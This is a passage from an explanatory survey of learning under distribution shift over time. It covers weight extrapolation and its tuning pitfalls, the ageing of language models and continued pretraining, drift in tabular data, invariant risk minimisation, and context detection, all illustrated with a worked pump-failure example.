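Linear extrapolation did worse than the newest model on every task, by 4 to 20 percentage points. (For satellite images, its printed average is lower than its worst case of 14.7, so one figure must be wrong, but both are far below 32.3.) Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier data, slightly beat the newest model only on the yearbooks, and ERM on all past data did so only on the satellite images. Both leads are smaller than the variation between repeated runs, and both methods did clearly worse than the newest model on paper titles.

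Madaan and colleagues started each period's training from the previous period's weights, so the newest model had been trained on every earlier period in order, not only on the newest data.

The news tasks measured performance by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. In a version of the summarisation task with yearly updates, the newest model had a perplexity of 7.58 over the next two years, while the linearly extrapolated model had 9.27, which is 22% higher.

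Shrinking was the only method that never did noticeable harm. It multiplies all of the newest model's weights by a number slightly below 1 to make the model less confident. In the yearly test it reached 7.56, a gain of 0.3%, and in the second year alone it gained about 1%. On Wild-Time its scores were within 0.02 points of the newest model's, which suggests that the weights were hardly shrunk there.

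Even the small gain on news may be unreliable, because Madaan and colleagues don't say which months' data they used to find the shrinking factor. They list one factor for each model size, such as 0.957 for the small T5, for all months and both tasks. Shrinking also isn't a forecast, because it ignores the direction in which the weights have been moving. The researchers found that repeated fine-tuning makes the weights grow over time, so shrinking may simply undo a side effect of the training method.

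### Settings chosen with future data

Extrapolation would have matched the newest model with a step of zero. It did worse because the steps that worked best on the latest data did not work on later data. A researcher who chooses the step that scores best on the later data will never see this problem. If any setting reproduces the newest model, a method tuned this way can't do worse than that model on those data, even if its forecasts are pure noise.

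Some earlier claims have this weakness. In 2024 Nylund and colleagues reported success with Time Vectors, a method that combines weight changes learned from text of different periods with weight changes learned for a task. Madaan and colleagues point out that the method uses unlabelled text from the target period as well as labelled examples from the future to choose its settings. Li, Armandpour and colleagues avoided this problem in *TiC-LM* (2025), a study of language models, by choosing their settings on the first 10 of 114 monthly steps.

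As a check, Madaan and colleagues used future data to choose the extrapolation step on the summarisation task. The best step fluctuated from month to month and was often below one or negative. So even with this unfair help, the best forecast was often a mixture of old checkpoints rather than a continuation of the trend.

### Why weights are hard to forecast

Networks with different weights can compute the same function. In the two-weight network above, swapping $a$ and $b$ leaves every output unchanged. Suppose this month's training had produced $a = 3.2$ and $b = 1.1$ instead of $a = 1.1$ and $b = 3.2$. The model would be just as good, but a full step from last month's weights would now give $a = 5.4$ and $b = -0.8$. For an input of 2, this forecast gives 2.8, while the sensible one in the table gives 0.8. A large network allows an enormous number of such swaps.

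Madaan and colleagues demonstrated the difficulty with artificial data whose true parameters followed a smooth curve. Extrapolating the weights worked well in linear regression, where only one set of weights fits the data best, but much less well with a small neural network on the same data. Starting each period's training from the last period's weights helps because it keeps successive checkpoints close together. On the news data this improved every method, but extrapolation still performed worse than the newest model.

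Random variation in training is a further difficulty, and a simple calculation shows how much it matters. Suppose a weight's ideal value rises by $d$ each month, and that each month's training misses the ideal value by a random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected squared error of a forecast with step $\alpha$ is

$$(1-\alpha)^2 d^2 + \bigl((1+\alpha)^2 + \alpha^2\bigr)\,\sigma^2$$

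The first term is the part of the trend that the forecast misses, and the second is the noise of the two checkpoints, which a longer step magnifies. The error is lowest at

$$\alpha = \frac{d^2 - \sigma^2}{d^2 + 2\sigma^2}$$

This is always below one, and it is negative when the monthly change is smaller than the noise. We would therefore expect the erratic step sizes on the news data if the weights had a real but weak trend, but they would also fit no trend at all.

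When a model's weights follow a curved path over time, linear extrapolation can become inaccurate further ahead. Suppose two weights define a straight boundary that rotates by 30 degrees each period. For the next period, the newest model's boundary is off by 30 degrees, while the extrapolated one is off by only about 6. Five periods ahead, the true boundary has turned 150 degrees from the newest model's, but the extrapolated one has turned only 56. Linear extrapolation can never turn the boundary by more than 75 degrees, however far ahead it forecasts.

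A sequence model such as DRAIN can in principle learn a curved path, but only from enough checkpoints. Five years of monthly news provide about 60, and the yearly datasets often provide only about ten, while even the small T5 has 70 million weights. Madaan and colleagues also tried learning a typical monthly change from the whole series of checkpoints, with an adjustable multiplier for longer forecasts. These forecasts also did worse than the newest model.

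### What the comparison leaves open

Madaan and colleagues left DRAIN and similar sequence models out of their study because these models need too many computing resources for large networks. They also left out gradient interpolation because it requires a network that takes time as an input, so their results provide little evidence about time embeddings. Helli and colleagues left DRAIN and gradient interpolation out of their main comparison because both have difficulty extrapolating beyond the near future.

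Newer methods forecast far fewer numbers. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) forecasts only how much each past model should contribute to an average. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) builds on low-rank adapters, which adjust a large weight matrix by adding the product of two thin ones. It keeps the thin matrices the same for all periods and inserts a small square matrix between them, and only this small matrix changes with time. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, this leaves 64 numbers to forecast instead of 65,536. Keeping the thin matrices fixed should also help with the swapping problem, since the 64 numbers have the same meaning in every period.

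This method ranked first in 14 of 15 settings, with models of 66 million to 8 billion weights, so the computing resources needed for weight forecasting are no longer a strong objection. The evidence for the method's accuracy on real drift is weaker, because a rank doesn't show the size of a gain, and the near-perfect accuracy highlighted in the abstract is on Rotating 2-Moons, an artificial dataset in which the pattern rotates steadily.

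The comparison also included no data with a strong, known cycle. Yearly data can't show seasons, and on the monthly news data nobody tried the obvious seasonal forecast of reusing the checkpoint from the same month of the previous year. If two opposite tasks alternate every period, for example, the right checkpoint for the next period is always the second newest. Madaan and colleagues conclude that progress depends on stating assumptions about how the data change. The example of two futures with the same past supports the same conclusion.

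### Dated tables

Tables of business records are a good place to look for useful cycles because deliveries, insurance and weather all depend on the calendar. TabReD, a benchmark of industrial datasets, trains models on earlier rows and tests them on later ones. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) found daily, weekly and yearly patterns in TabReD's data.

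Cai and Ye nevertheless got their largest improvement from training on newer data. Researchers normally hold back the most recent data to decide when to stop training, so the model never learns from the rows closest in time to the ones it must predict. Cai and Ye trained on those rows and held back older ones instead, which improved performance by 2.18% on average across 11 methods.

Giving the models the time as an input then added much less. An embedding with daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles improved three models by 0.54% on average. The raw timestamp made them slightly worse (−0.05%), as did splitting the date into parts such as year, month and day (−0.39%). One possible reason for the small gain is that the cycles are mostly covariate shift. For example, more people order food at weekends, but a given order takes just as long to cook.

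In *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, Cai and Ye (2025) later used the date to reinterpret each input. A salary that was high ten years ago may be ordinary today, so their method learns how to shift, stretch and reshape the values in each column depending on the date. They applied it to TabM, a neural network for tables.

| Method | Average rank on eight datasets (lower is better) |
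|---|---|
| TabM with reinterpreted inputs | 3.50 |
| CatBoost (boosted decision trees, no special treatment of time) | 4.375 |
| TabM with a time embedding | 5.125 |
| TabM | 7.25 |

The reinterpreted inputs improved TabM on seven of the eight datasets, so knowing the time has some benefit. But the ranks make the differences look larger than they are. On the insurance data, for example, TabM scored 0.9640 without the method and 0.9641 with it.

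Helli and colleagues instead pretrained a network, Drift-Resilient TabPFN, on about 30 million simulated datasets in which the relations between variables changed over time, so that it would learn how drift tends to continue. They tested it on 8 artificial and 10 real datasets that it had not seen. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which for two classes is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

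| Method, tested on later periods | Artificial data | Real data |
|---|---|---|
| Drift-Resilient TabPFN | 0.844 | 0.822 |
| Best method not designed for drift | 0.749 | 0.820 |
| CatBoost, all periods, period number as an input | 0.730 | 0.796 |
| CatBoost, all periods, no period number | 0.613 | 0.794 |
| CatBoost, last period only | 0.684 | 0.752 |

Simulated drift and even a simple period number helped a great deal on the artificial data, but both gains almost disappeared on the real data. The new network still gave more reliable probabilities there, reducing the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.083 to 0.062. Helli and colleagues note that the artificial datasets had stronger shifts on average and that real shifts are more complex.

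Training CatBoost on only the last period worked better than ignoring time on the artificial data, but worse on the real data, where the datasets were small and the older rows were still useful. Older rows can also hurt, however, when a model looks up similar past rows for each new case. *TabDivER* (2026) reports that on TabReD this often retrieves rows that look relevant but are out of date, because the relation between the columns and the label has since changed.

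A larger benchmark in *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 datasets. Pretrained networks for tables seemed to do badly on dated data, but these networks struggle with large tables, and 57% of the dated datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. Once the analysis controlled for dataset size, the effect of dated data was no longer significant. This result is about which kind of model does best, not how much drift hurts each one.

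### How language models age

A language model learns from text up to a cutoff date, and people then use it for months or years. Madaan and colleagues found that a news summariser last trained in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity on later months than one updated monthly.

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured the effect by training models of 411 million weights, each on web text from a single year. For each pair of years, they tested a model trained on one year on text from the other, and compared its loss with that of a model trained on the test year. The extra loss grew steadily with the distance between the years, and was larger when a model predicted later text than when it predicted earlier text. Some of this drift comes from how the text was collected. In 2017, for example, the project that supplies the web pages widened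 its coverage, and the number of websites doubled in one collection and tripled in others.

The way a test's questions are written also affects whether it shows ageing. Over 26 months, eight leading models in *Test of Time* (2025) showed no decline after their cutoffs on questions that a language model had written from scientific papers. A decline appeared when the researchers turned the same papers into fill-in-the-gap questions. A flat score is therefore weak evidence that a model is up to date.

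The usual remedy is *continued pretraining*, in which developers resume a model's original training on newer text. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models of 1 to 8 billion weights and tested them on questions drawn from daily news. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.043 for events after the original training cutoff and 0.027 for earlier events. Each model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

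Individual answers changed in both directions more than these averages show. On true-or-false questions about events after the cutoff, one model with 7 billion weights corrected 25.3% of its answers but got 13.1% wrong that it had previously got right. It improved even more on events before the cutoff, so part of its gain may reflect better question answering in general rather than new knowledge. The new text also repeated much of the old, since only 30–40% of the web addresses were absent from earlier collections. Öncel and colleagues think this repetition explains why the models forgot so little. The updated models also did better, by 0.028 on average, on articles published after the new training text ended, so a newer model is better prepared for the near future even without a forecast of it.

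Developers who update a model over longer periods have to decide how much old text to repeat. Li and colleagues updated models with 3 billion weights through 114 monthly web collections, from 2013 to 2024. With suitable training schedules and some old text in every update, these models nearly matched a series retrained from scratch about every two years, with 2.6 times less computation. Without old text, they lost much of what they had learned from the earlier web. But the best share of old text depends on the subject. Repeating it improved results on mathematics and on NumPy, a stable programming library, but worsened them on PyTorch, which changes quickly.

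Thomas and colleagues also found mixed results. Training on only the last five years of data usually predicted the next year's general web text and medical abstracts better than training on all of it, but there was no clear advantage for scientific papers. When they had a fixed budget for labelled examples of software vulnerabilities, taking them all from the latest year instead of from all past years raised the next year's accuracy by 2.63 percentage points on average.

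Forecasting did work in the same study when Thomas and colleagues predicted models' test scores instead of their weights, using 19 open models and 12 dated datasets. Assuming that next year's score will equal this year's reduced the average error by about a third, compared with averaging all past scores. With monthly scores, the reduction was about a fifth, and every forecasting method that modelled how scores change over time did better still. A score is a single number with the same meaning every month, so these forecasts avoid the problem of equivalent weights, and noise affects one quantity instead of millions.

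## Telling what stays the same from what changes

In most real drift, much of what a model has learned stays true. A traffic camera's pictures get darker every winter, for example, but cars keep their shape. Methods that forecast a whole model still treat every weight as if it may change. A learner that can separate what changes from what stays the same can estimate the constant part from all its past data, which leaves fewer parameters to track or forecast.

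### Three kinds of invariance

An *invariance* is a relation or prediction that stays the same across a stated set of *environments*. An environment is a set of conditions, such as a period, place or user, under which data come from one distribution. Whether something is invariant depends on which environments are in the set. If a canteen sells 100 lunches every weekday but not at weekends, its sales are invariant across weekdays but not across all seven days. Researchers use the word "invariance" for at least three different properties.

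*Output invariance* means that a predictor's output stays the same when some nuisance, such as the brightness of a picture, changes. A predictor $f$ has this property if $f(T(x)) = f(x)$ for every input $x$ and every alteration $T$ in a stated set. The definition does not use the correct labels, so a predictor that outputs "car" for every picture satisfies it.

*Predictive invariance* is a property of a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, call a representation invariant if a single predictor $w$ on top of it is the best possible one in every environment at once. For squared loss, this requires

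$$E[Y^e \mid \Phi(X^e) = h] = E[Y^{e'} \mid \Phi(X^{e'}) = h]$$

for any two environments $e$ and $e'$ and every feature value $h$ that occurs in both.

An *intervention* is an outside change to how a variable gets its value, as when a technician replaces a part. The mechanism that produces the label from its direct causes has *causal invariance* if it stays the same when someone intervenes on variables other than the label.

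A relation can have predictive invariance without being causal. Suppose a vibration sensor reacts to pump failures the same way at every factory, and failures are equally common at each. The reading then predicts failures equally well everywhere. But the vibration is an effect of the failure, so if someone clamps the sensor, the reading no longer predicts failures, while the pumps still fail from the same causes.

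Even a method that makes no causal claims must choose which statistical condition defines stability, and the wrong choice can discard useful information. In the earlier diagnosis example, 80% of sick people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. The share of sick people with a fever stays at 80% whatever the prevalence. But the share of feverish people who are sick rises from 30% to 77% as the prevalence rises from 5% to 30%. A learner that accepts only features that imply the same probability of disease everywhere would therefore ignore fever.

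*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) matches three such conditions to three causal structures. One condition requires the features to be independent of the environment given the label, another requires the label to be independent of the environment given the features, and the third requires the features to have the same distribution in every environment. The method measures how badly a representation violates each condition and gives the most weight to the condition that the representation can satisfy while still predicting well. This requires environments that differ enough to distinguish the three structures.

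### A stable cause and a cue that flips

A factory wants to predict each morning whether a pump will fail that day. The pump's bearing is worn half of the time. The pump fails on 75% of days when the bearing is worn and on 25% of days when it is sound. A warning lamp also reacts to a developing failure, and it is right 90% of the time whether the bearing is worn or sound. But some technicians wire the lamp backwards, which makes it wrong 90% of the time.

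| Rule | Error, normal wiring | Error, reversed wiring | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bearing and lamp, learned under normal wiring | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Uses the bearing only | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Uses bearing and lamp, knows the current wiring | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Under normal wiring, the lamp is more reliable than the bearing whenever the two disagree, so the best rule that uses both always makes the same prediction as the lamp alone. The bearing affects only how confident the prediction should be.

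ERM on a mixed record relies on the lamp only when most of the record comes from normal wiring. If a share $s$ of the record does, the lamp is right in $0.1 + 0.8s$ of all cases, which exceeds the bearing's 75% only when $s$ is above 81%. With an even mixture, ERM finds the rule that uses only the bearing. The risk of using ERM is greatest when reversals are rare in the record and common later.

The same threshold applies to a learner that guesses the current wiring. If its guess is right with probability $q$, following the lamp according to that guess gives an error of $0.9 - 0.8q$. This is lower than the error from using the bearing only if $q$ is above 81%, so a less certain learner should ignore the lamp.

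### Invariant risk minimisation

Suppose now that no training data come from reversed wiring, but that the lamp is right 90% of the time at one factory and 80% at another. It beats the bearing at both. ERM therefore follows the lamp, and so does a method that minimises the error at the worse of the two factories. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the difference between the factories as a warning. It solves

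$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \sum_{e} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every training environment } e$$

where $R_e$ is the risk in environment $e$. The learner looks for the most accurate predictor, but only among those that no single environment would want to adjust. If the features include the lamp, the right level of confidence in it is 90% at one factory and 80% at the other, so no single $w$ is best at both. The bearing deserves 75% confidence at both, so IRM keeps the bearing and drops the lamp.

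The argument depends on a loss that scores confidence. If the loss measured only whether answers were right or wrong, "follow the lamp" would be the best rule at both factories, and the constraint would not exclude it.

These numbers match an experiment in which Arjovsky and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green. The colour agreed with the label for 90% of the pictures in one training environment and 80% in the other, but for only 10% in the test. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) works out the same case with two binary signals. With labels of −1 and 1 and half the squared error as the loss, ERM's predictor has a loss of 0.985 after the reversal, compared with 0.375 for IRM's and 0.5 for a predictor that always gives 0, which favours neither label.

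The constraint is hard to enforce on a neural network because checking it means solving a second optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty, in a version they called IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole predictor, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies all its outputs. The penalty is zero if scaling the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the loss in any environment.

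### Why the method often fails

IRM depends on environments that vary the right things. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, warns that misleading features can otherwise look invariant, and so treats the choice of environments as part of the scientific problem. A lamp that is right 90% of the time at every training factory passes the test as easily as the bearing does. When the environments are past periods in a dated record, IRM faces the earlier problem of two futures with the same past, because a lamp that no one has yet rewired looks as permanent as a physical law.

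Even when environments vary, a learner may need many of them to tell stable features from unstable ones. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) showed that, in a linear model with unlimited data from each environment, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than unstable features. Otherwise it relies on unstable features. With two factories and two lamps, for example, the second lamp may be more reliable at the factory where the first is less reliable, so some combination of the two can look equally reliable at both factories. Pictures can contain thousands of unstable features, so IRM could need thousands of environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had derived a similar requirement, but found that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

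For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that a predictor can almost minimise the penalised objective and behave like the invariant one on nearly all the training data, yet behave like ERM's predictor in environments far enough from those in training. If the unstable correlations reverse in those environments, its accuracy is almost zero. This is possible because the training data barely constrain a flexible model on inputs unlike any they contain. The theorem shows that a low value of the objective doesn't rule out such a predictor, but not that training would find it.

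Kamath and colleagues demonstrated a further weakness of the practical penalty by changing the numbers. Suppose the bearing is right 90% of the time and the lamp is right 80% of the time at one training factory and 75% at the other. After the lamp reverses, the loss is 0.18 for the original IRM objective, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the version with a single multiplier. A single multiplier can't reveal that a predictor is too confident in some cases and too cautious in others if the two errors cancel out. All three predictors still make the same yes-or-no decisions here, so the higher losses come from their stated confidence.

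Experiments on images were also discouraging. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared nine algorithms under the same conditions on a benchmark called DomainBed, and ERM did as well as the best. How the settings were chosen mattered more than many claimed improvements. ERM's average accuracy was 63.8%, 67.0% or 68.9% depending on the selection method, and on one of the seven datasets it ranged from 34.2% to 58.5%. The highest figures came from choosing settings with data from the test environment, an unfair advantage that also makes forecasts of model weights look better than they are. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues concluded in *Context is Environment* (2023) that still no method convincingly outperformed ERM on the standard benchmarks.

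One reason may be that ERM handles some shifts better than the usual theory suggests. *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues, 2023) considers a target that is the sum of a simple function of one input and a complex function of another. ERM learns the simple part much more accurately, so even a large shift in the simple input multiplies only a small error. Suppose the training error is 0.01, of which the simple part contributes 0.0001. After the shift, some combinations of inputs are up to 100 times as common, but no value of the complex input is more than twice as common. The standard bound on the new error is 1, while the paper's bound is 0.06. However, the result covers only covariate shift, so it does not apply to a rewired lamp.

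Later researchers mostly accept these criticisms and try to repair the method. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) concludes that IRMv1 "does not reliably achieve the intended invariance" and extends its penalty to artificial environments beyond the observed ones. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) treats IRM as an approximate stand-in for true invariance and uses a causal method to look for its worst-case risk. Behnam and Wang report state-of-the-art accuracy on three of DomainBed's image datasets. Those datasets divide images by style or source, not by date, so the gain may not carry over to drift.

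### What invariance discards

Even when IRM works perfectly, it may not be what the user wants. In the pump example, its error is 25%, while a rule that takes the wiring into account has an error of 10%. Gupta and colleagues object to invariance for this reason, arguing that it removes too much information about the task. The loss is worth accepting if the next environment could be anything, but not if the learner can identify its environment.

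The conflict between the two goals depends partly on which inputs we count. Given the bearing, the lamp and the wiring, the chance of failure is the same at every factory. The relation looked unstable only because the wiring was missing from the inputs. Adding the wiring makes the cue reliable, just as adding the day of the week turned a changing label into a fixed function in the earlier examples.

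Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Invariant Policy Learning* about agents that choose actions. Their agent observes some facts about a case, picks an action and receives a reward, as when a doctor chooses a dose. The mix of cases can differ between environments, but the reward always depends in the same way on the action and the facts of the case, including those the agent can't observe.

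They argue that invariance matters only if the agent can't observe everything that affects the reward. If it can, the best action for a given case is the same in every environment, and ordinary learning from enough varied cases will find it. If something is hidden, an observed fact can predict it well in one environment and badly in another. The agent should then base its *policy*, meaning its rule for choosing actions, on facts whose relation to the reward stays stable. Under suitable assumptions, the best such policy also works in unseen environments. This guarantee concerns performance in the worst environment, so a policy that adapts may still be better for an agent that mostly meets familiar ones.

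### A constant part and a part that changes

Full adaptation wastes data in the opposite way, because a learner that starts afresh after each change discards what stays the same across periods. Suppose that a technician visits the pump and may have rewired the lamp. One learner discards its old data and learns a new prediction for each of the four combinations of bearing and lamp, guessing for any combination it has not yet seen. Another keeps what it has learned about the bearing and only has to work out whether the lamp is now normal or reversed. The table shows their expected errors.

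| Days with known outcomes since the visit | Relearns everything | Relearns only the wiring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

After three days, the learner that started from scratch still does worse than the bearing alone would, while the other learner's error is close to the lowest possible.

Lazzaretto, Peters and Pfister (2024), in *Invariant Subspace Decomposition*, develop this idea for linear prediction. The label at time $t$ is a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus noise, and the weights $\gamma_t$ may change. The method splits them into two parts:

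$$\gamma_t = \beta^{\text{inv}} + \delta_t^{\text{res}}$$

The first part is constant and the second varies. The split doesn't have to follow the original inputs. For example, the sum of two inputs might have a constant effect while the effect of their difference changes.

1. It cuts the historical record into windows and measures how the inputs correlate in each.
2. It looks for groups of input combinations that are uncorrelated with one another in every window. Without this condition, a change in one group's effect would also alter the best weights for the others.
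3. It checks which groups have the same effect on the label in every window, and estimates those effects from the whole record.
4. It fits the remaining effects to the latest data only.

With $n$ historical observations, $m$ recent ones and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, relearning all the weights from recent data gives an expected squared error of at least $\sigma^2 p/m$. If $p_{\text{inv}}$ dimensions are constant and $p_{\text{res}}$ vary, the split reduces this to roughly

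$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{p_{\text{inv}}}{n} + \frac{p_{\text{res}}}{m}\right)$$

One of the simulations had ten inputs, seven constant dimensions, 6,000 historical observations and a noise variance of 0.64. With 15 recent observations, the formulas give 0.43 for relearning everything and 0.13 for the split. Relearning everything would need about 50 recent observations to reach 0.13. The split also had a large advantage in the simulations when windows were short, but most of it had disappeared with 100 recent observations.

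The formula assumes that the learner already knows which dimensions are constant. Lazzaretto and colleagues describe finding these dimensions as the main limitation of their method, since both the grouping and the check for constancy are sensitive to noise and need a long record. The dimensions must also stay constant in the future, which no record can guarantee. The changing part, however, can take values never seen before.

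They also tested the method on a physical device, a tunnel with a light sensor at one end. A strong light shone through two polarising filters, and two weak lights bypassed them. Turning the filters changed how much the strong light affected the sensor, but not how much the weak lights did. The learner's data didn't include the filters' angle. The table shows the share of the variance in the sensor's readings that each model explained. A negative figure means the model did worse than always predicting the average.

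| Model fitted to the first 7,000 readings | Those readings | Next 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Constant part only | 0.019 | 0.062 |
| Ordinary regression | 0.558 | −10.703 |
| Regression for the worst past window | 0.477 | −2.194 |

The constant part was the only one of the three that remained safe to use, but it explained just 6% of the variance. Adding a changing part fitted to the last eight readings worked slightly better than relearning everything from those readings. The theory also predicts a small gain, because only one of the three dimensions was constant. Separating the constant part from the changing part is most useful when most of the relation is stable and new labels are scarce.

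Neural networks need a different way to separate what stays the same from what changes. *Learning Time-Aware Causal Representation for Model Generalization in Evolving Domains* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) assumes that three hidden factors determine a label: causes that stay the same, causes that evolve, and a factor that describes how the effect of the causes drifts. Its method, SYNC, encodes each input as a fixed part and a changing part, and a recurrent network learns how the changing part develops. Training discourages the two parts from sharing information and favours features that examples of the same class have in common.

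He and colleagues motivate their method, SYNC, with a traffic camera whose pictures show cars mostly by day. An earlier model had learned to predict "car" in daylight and "no car" at night. SYNC focuses more on the vehicles themselves, and the researchers report that it outperforms earlier methods on artificial and real data. They prove that it can find the best causal predictor for each period if the assumed factors account for everything in the data.

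Daylight can be a useful or misleading cue, depending on the environments the camera will face. If a road has fewer cars at night, it will probably have fewer tomorrow night too, so the time of day helps in interpreting a blurred picture. The same cue could mislead on a road to a nightclub, where there could be more cars at night. A time-indexed rule uses this kind of correlation, so a method that removes every non-causal cue also loses some of the benefit of knowing the time.

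### Must a robust agent learn a causal model?

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. Regret here is the gap between the agent's expected reward and that of the best policy for a given shift. A causal model is a graph showing which variables directly affect which, together with the probabilities of each variable given its causes.

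The shifts in the theorem are interventions that change a variable's value in a fixed way, for example by setting, moving or reversing it. They can also be random mixtures of such interventions. For almost all decision problems the theorem covers, the best policies for all these shifts determine the causal model of the variables that affect the reward. Policies with small regret determine an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, an agent with an accurate causal model can work out a good policy for every shift.

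The pump shows how behaviour can reveal causal knowledge. Suppose an agent scores 1 for correctly predicting whether the pump will fail and 0 otherwise, without seeing the bearing or the lamp. We tell it that with probability $q$ someone has fitted a worn bearing, and that otherwise someone has made failure impossible. The chance of failure is then $0.75q$, so the best agent switches its prediction to "failure" when $q$ passes 2/3. An observer who sees the switch at 2/3 can calculate that a worn bearing causes failure with probability $0.5/(2/3) = 0.75$. If the agent's regret can be up to 0.05, the switch may occur between 0.63 and 0.70, and the observer's estimate may be between 0.71 and 0.79.

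To respond correctly to other shifts, an agent needs to know the direction of causation. If we tell it that someone has set the lamp to stay on, it should not change its forecast of failure, but if we tell it that someone has fitted a worn bearing, it should raise the forecast. An agent can't always learn this difference from ordinary records. In the pump example, the data could be exactly the same whether worn bearings cause failures or failures cause worn bearings. An agent that handles both shifts well must have got the direction from another source, such as experiments or prior assumptions.

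The theorem's most important premise is that the agent knows which shift has happened. Richens and Everitt reply that unknown shifts are harder, and that an agent that does well without this information would do equally well if it received the information and ignored it. Their argument is sound, so the conclusion extends to agents that do well without knowing the shift, but such agents may not exist. If the agent doesn't know how the lamp is wired, no rule based on the bearing and the lamp has an average error below 25% over the two wirings, so the agent's regret must be at least 0.15 under one of them. The theorem describes what an agent needs to know about the world to use information about a change, but not how the agent could get that information.

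The conclusion is also weaker than the title may suggest. An agent counts as having "learned" a causal model if someone could in principle reconstruct one from its policies for all the shifts. An agent that looked up the right policy for every shift in an enormous table would qualify, even if nothing inside it resembled a causal graph. In simulations with 1,000 small random environments, Richens and Everitt did recover approximate causal models from agents' decisions alone. But they could observe the agents' choices under many interventions, which users of a real system can seldom do.

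The theorem also applies only when the agent's decision does not affect the environment. It therefore covers forecasts and diagnoses but not agents that change their environment, though Richens and Everitt expect it can be extended to them.

Finally, the agent must cope with interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer kinds of shift requires less causal knowledge, and for many predictable changes it may require almost none. The canteen cook who prepares what sold on the same day last week has no regret on any day of a regular week and needs only a list of seven numbers. To cope equally well with news that the office is closing a floor or that a rival café has opened, the cook would have to know why people come to the canteen.

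## Recognising a new context and adapting to it

An agent that knows the right response to every change still has to find out which change has happened. After a technician visits the pump, for example, an agent with good rules for both wirings has to choose between them. It chooses based on the *context*, the information available at prediction time about which environment it is in, such as a date, recent inputs, known outcomes or a written notice.

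Coping with changing contexts takes four abilities:

- noticing that something has changed, as when the lamp is wrong three days in a row
- identifying a context the agent has met before, such as reversed wiring
- learning a new context from few examples, as when the technician installs a buzzer and the agent has to work out what it means
- forecasting which context comes next, for example because technicians switch the wiring at almost every visit

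Only forecasting allows anticipation. Noticing, identifying and learning all start after the change, although a fast enough learner may lose very little by this.

### Two stored rules and three examples

Suppose the wiring was normal before the visit, and the agent now has three days with known outcomes. The lamp was wrong, then right, then wrong. Under normal wiring, where the lamp is right 90% of the time, this sequence has a probability of 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. Under reversed wiring it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, nine times as high. (The bearing affects failures in the same way under both wirings, so it cancels out.) Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds the agent held beforehand:

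$$\frac{P(\text{reversed} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{normal} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data} \mid \text{reversed})}{P(\text{data} \mid \text{normal})} \times \frac{P(\text{reversed})}{P(\text{normal})}$$

A learned switching pattern can supply these prior odds.

| What the agent knows about past visits | Chance of reversed wiring before the examples | Chance after them | Best cue now | Expected error |
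|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 90% | Lamp, read backwards | 0.18 |
| 18 of 20 switched the wiring | 90% | 98.8% | Lamp, read backwards | 0.11 |
| 1 of 20 switched the wiring | 5% | 32% | Bearing | 0.25 |

After the same three examples, one agent concludes that the wiring has changed while another remains doubtful. The pattern also helps before any examples arrive, because an agent that expects a switch can read the lamp backwards on the first day, with an expected error of 0.18. An agent that has no information about past visits has to rely on the bearing, with an error of 0.25.

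The agent forecasts by applying the switching pattern to its current belief. If it is 98.8% sure that the wiring is reversed, and nine visits in ten switch the wiring, the chance of reversed wiring after the next visit is 0.988 × 0.1 + 0.012 × 0.9, or about 11%, so it should plan to read the lamp normally after that visit. This is how one makes predictions in a *hidden Markov model*, a Markov chain whose state the observer must infer from its outputs.

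The calculation assumes that one of the two stored rules is correct. Suppose the technician instead installed a faulty lamp that is right half the time. After nine days, there is a 51% chance that the agent is more than 99.8% sure of one of its two rules, though both are wrong. To notice a new context, the agent needs a further hypothesis, such as "the lamp is now useless" or "something else has changed".

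### Detecting a change

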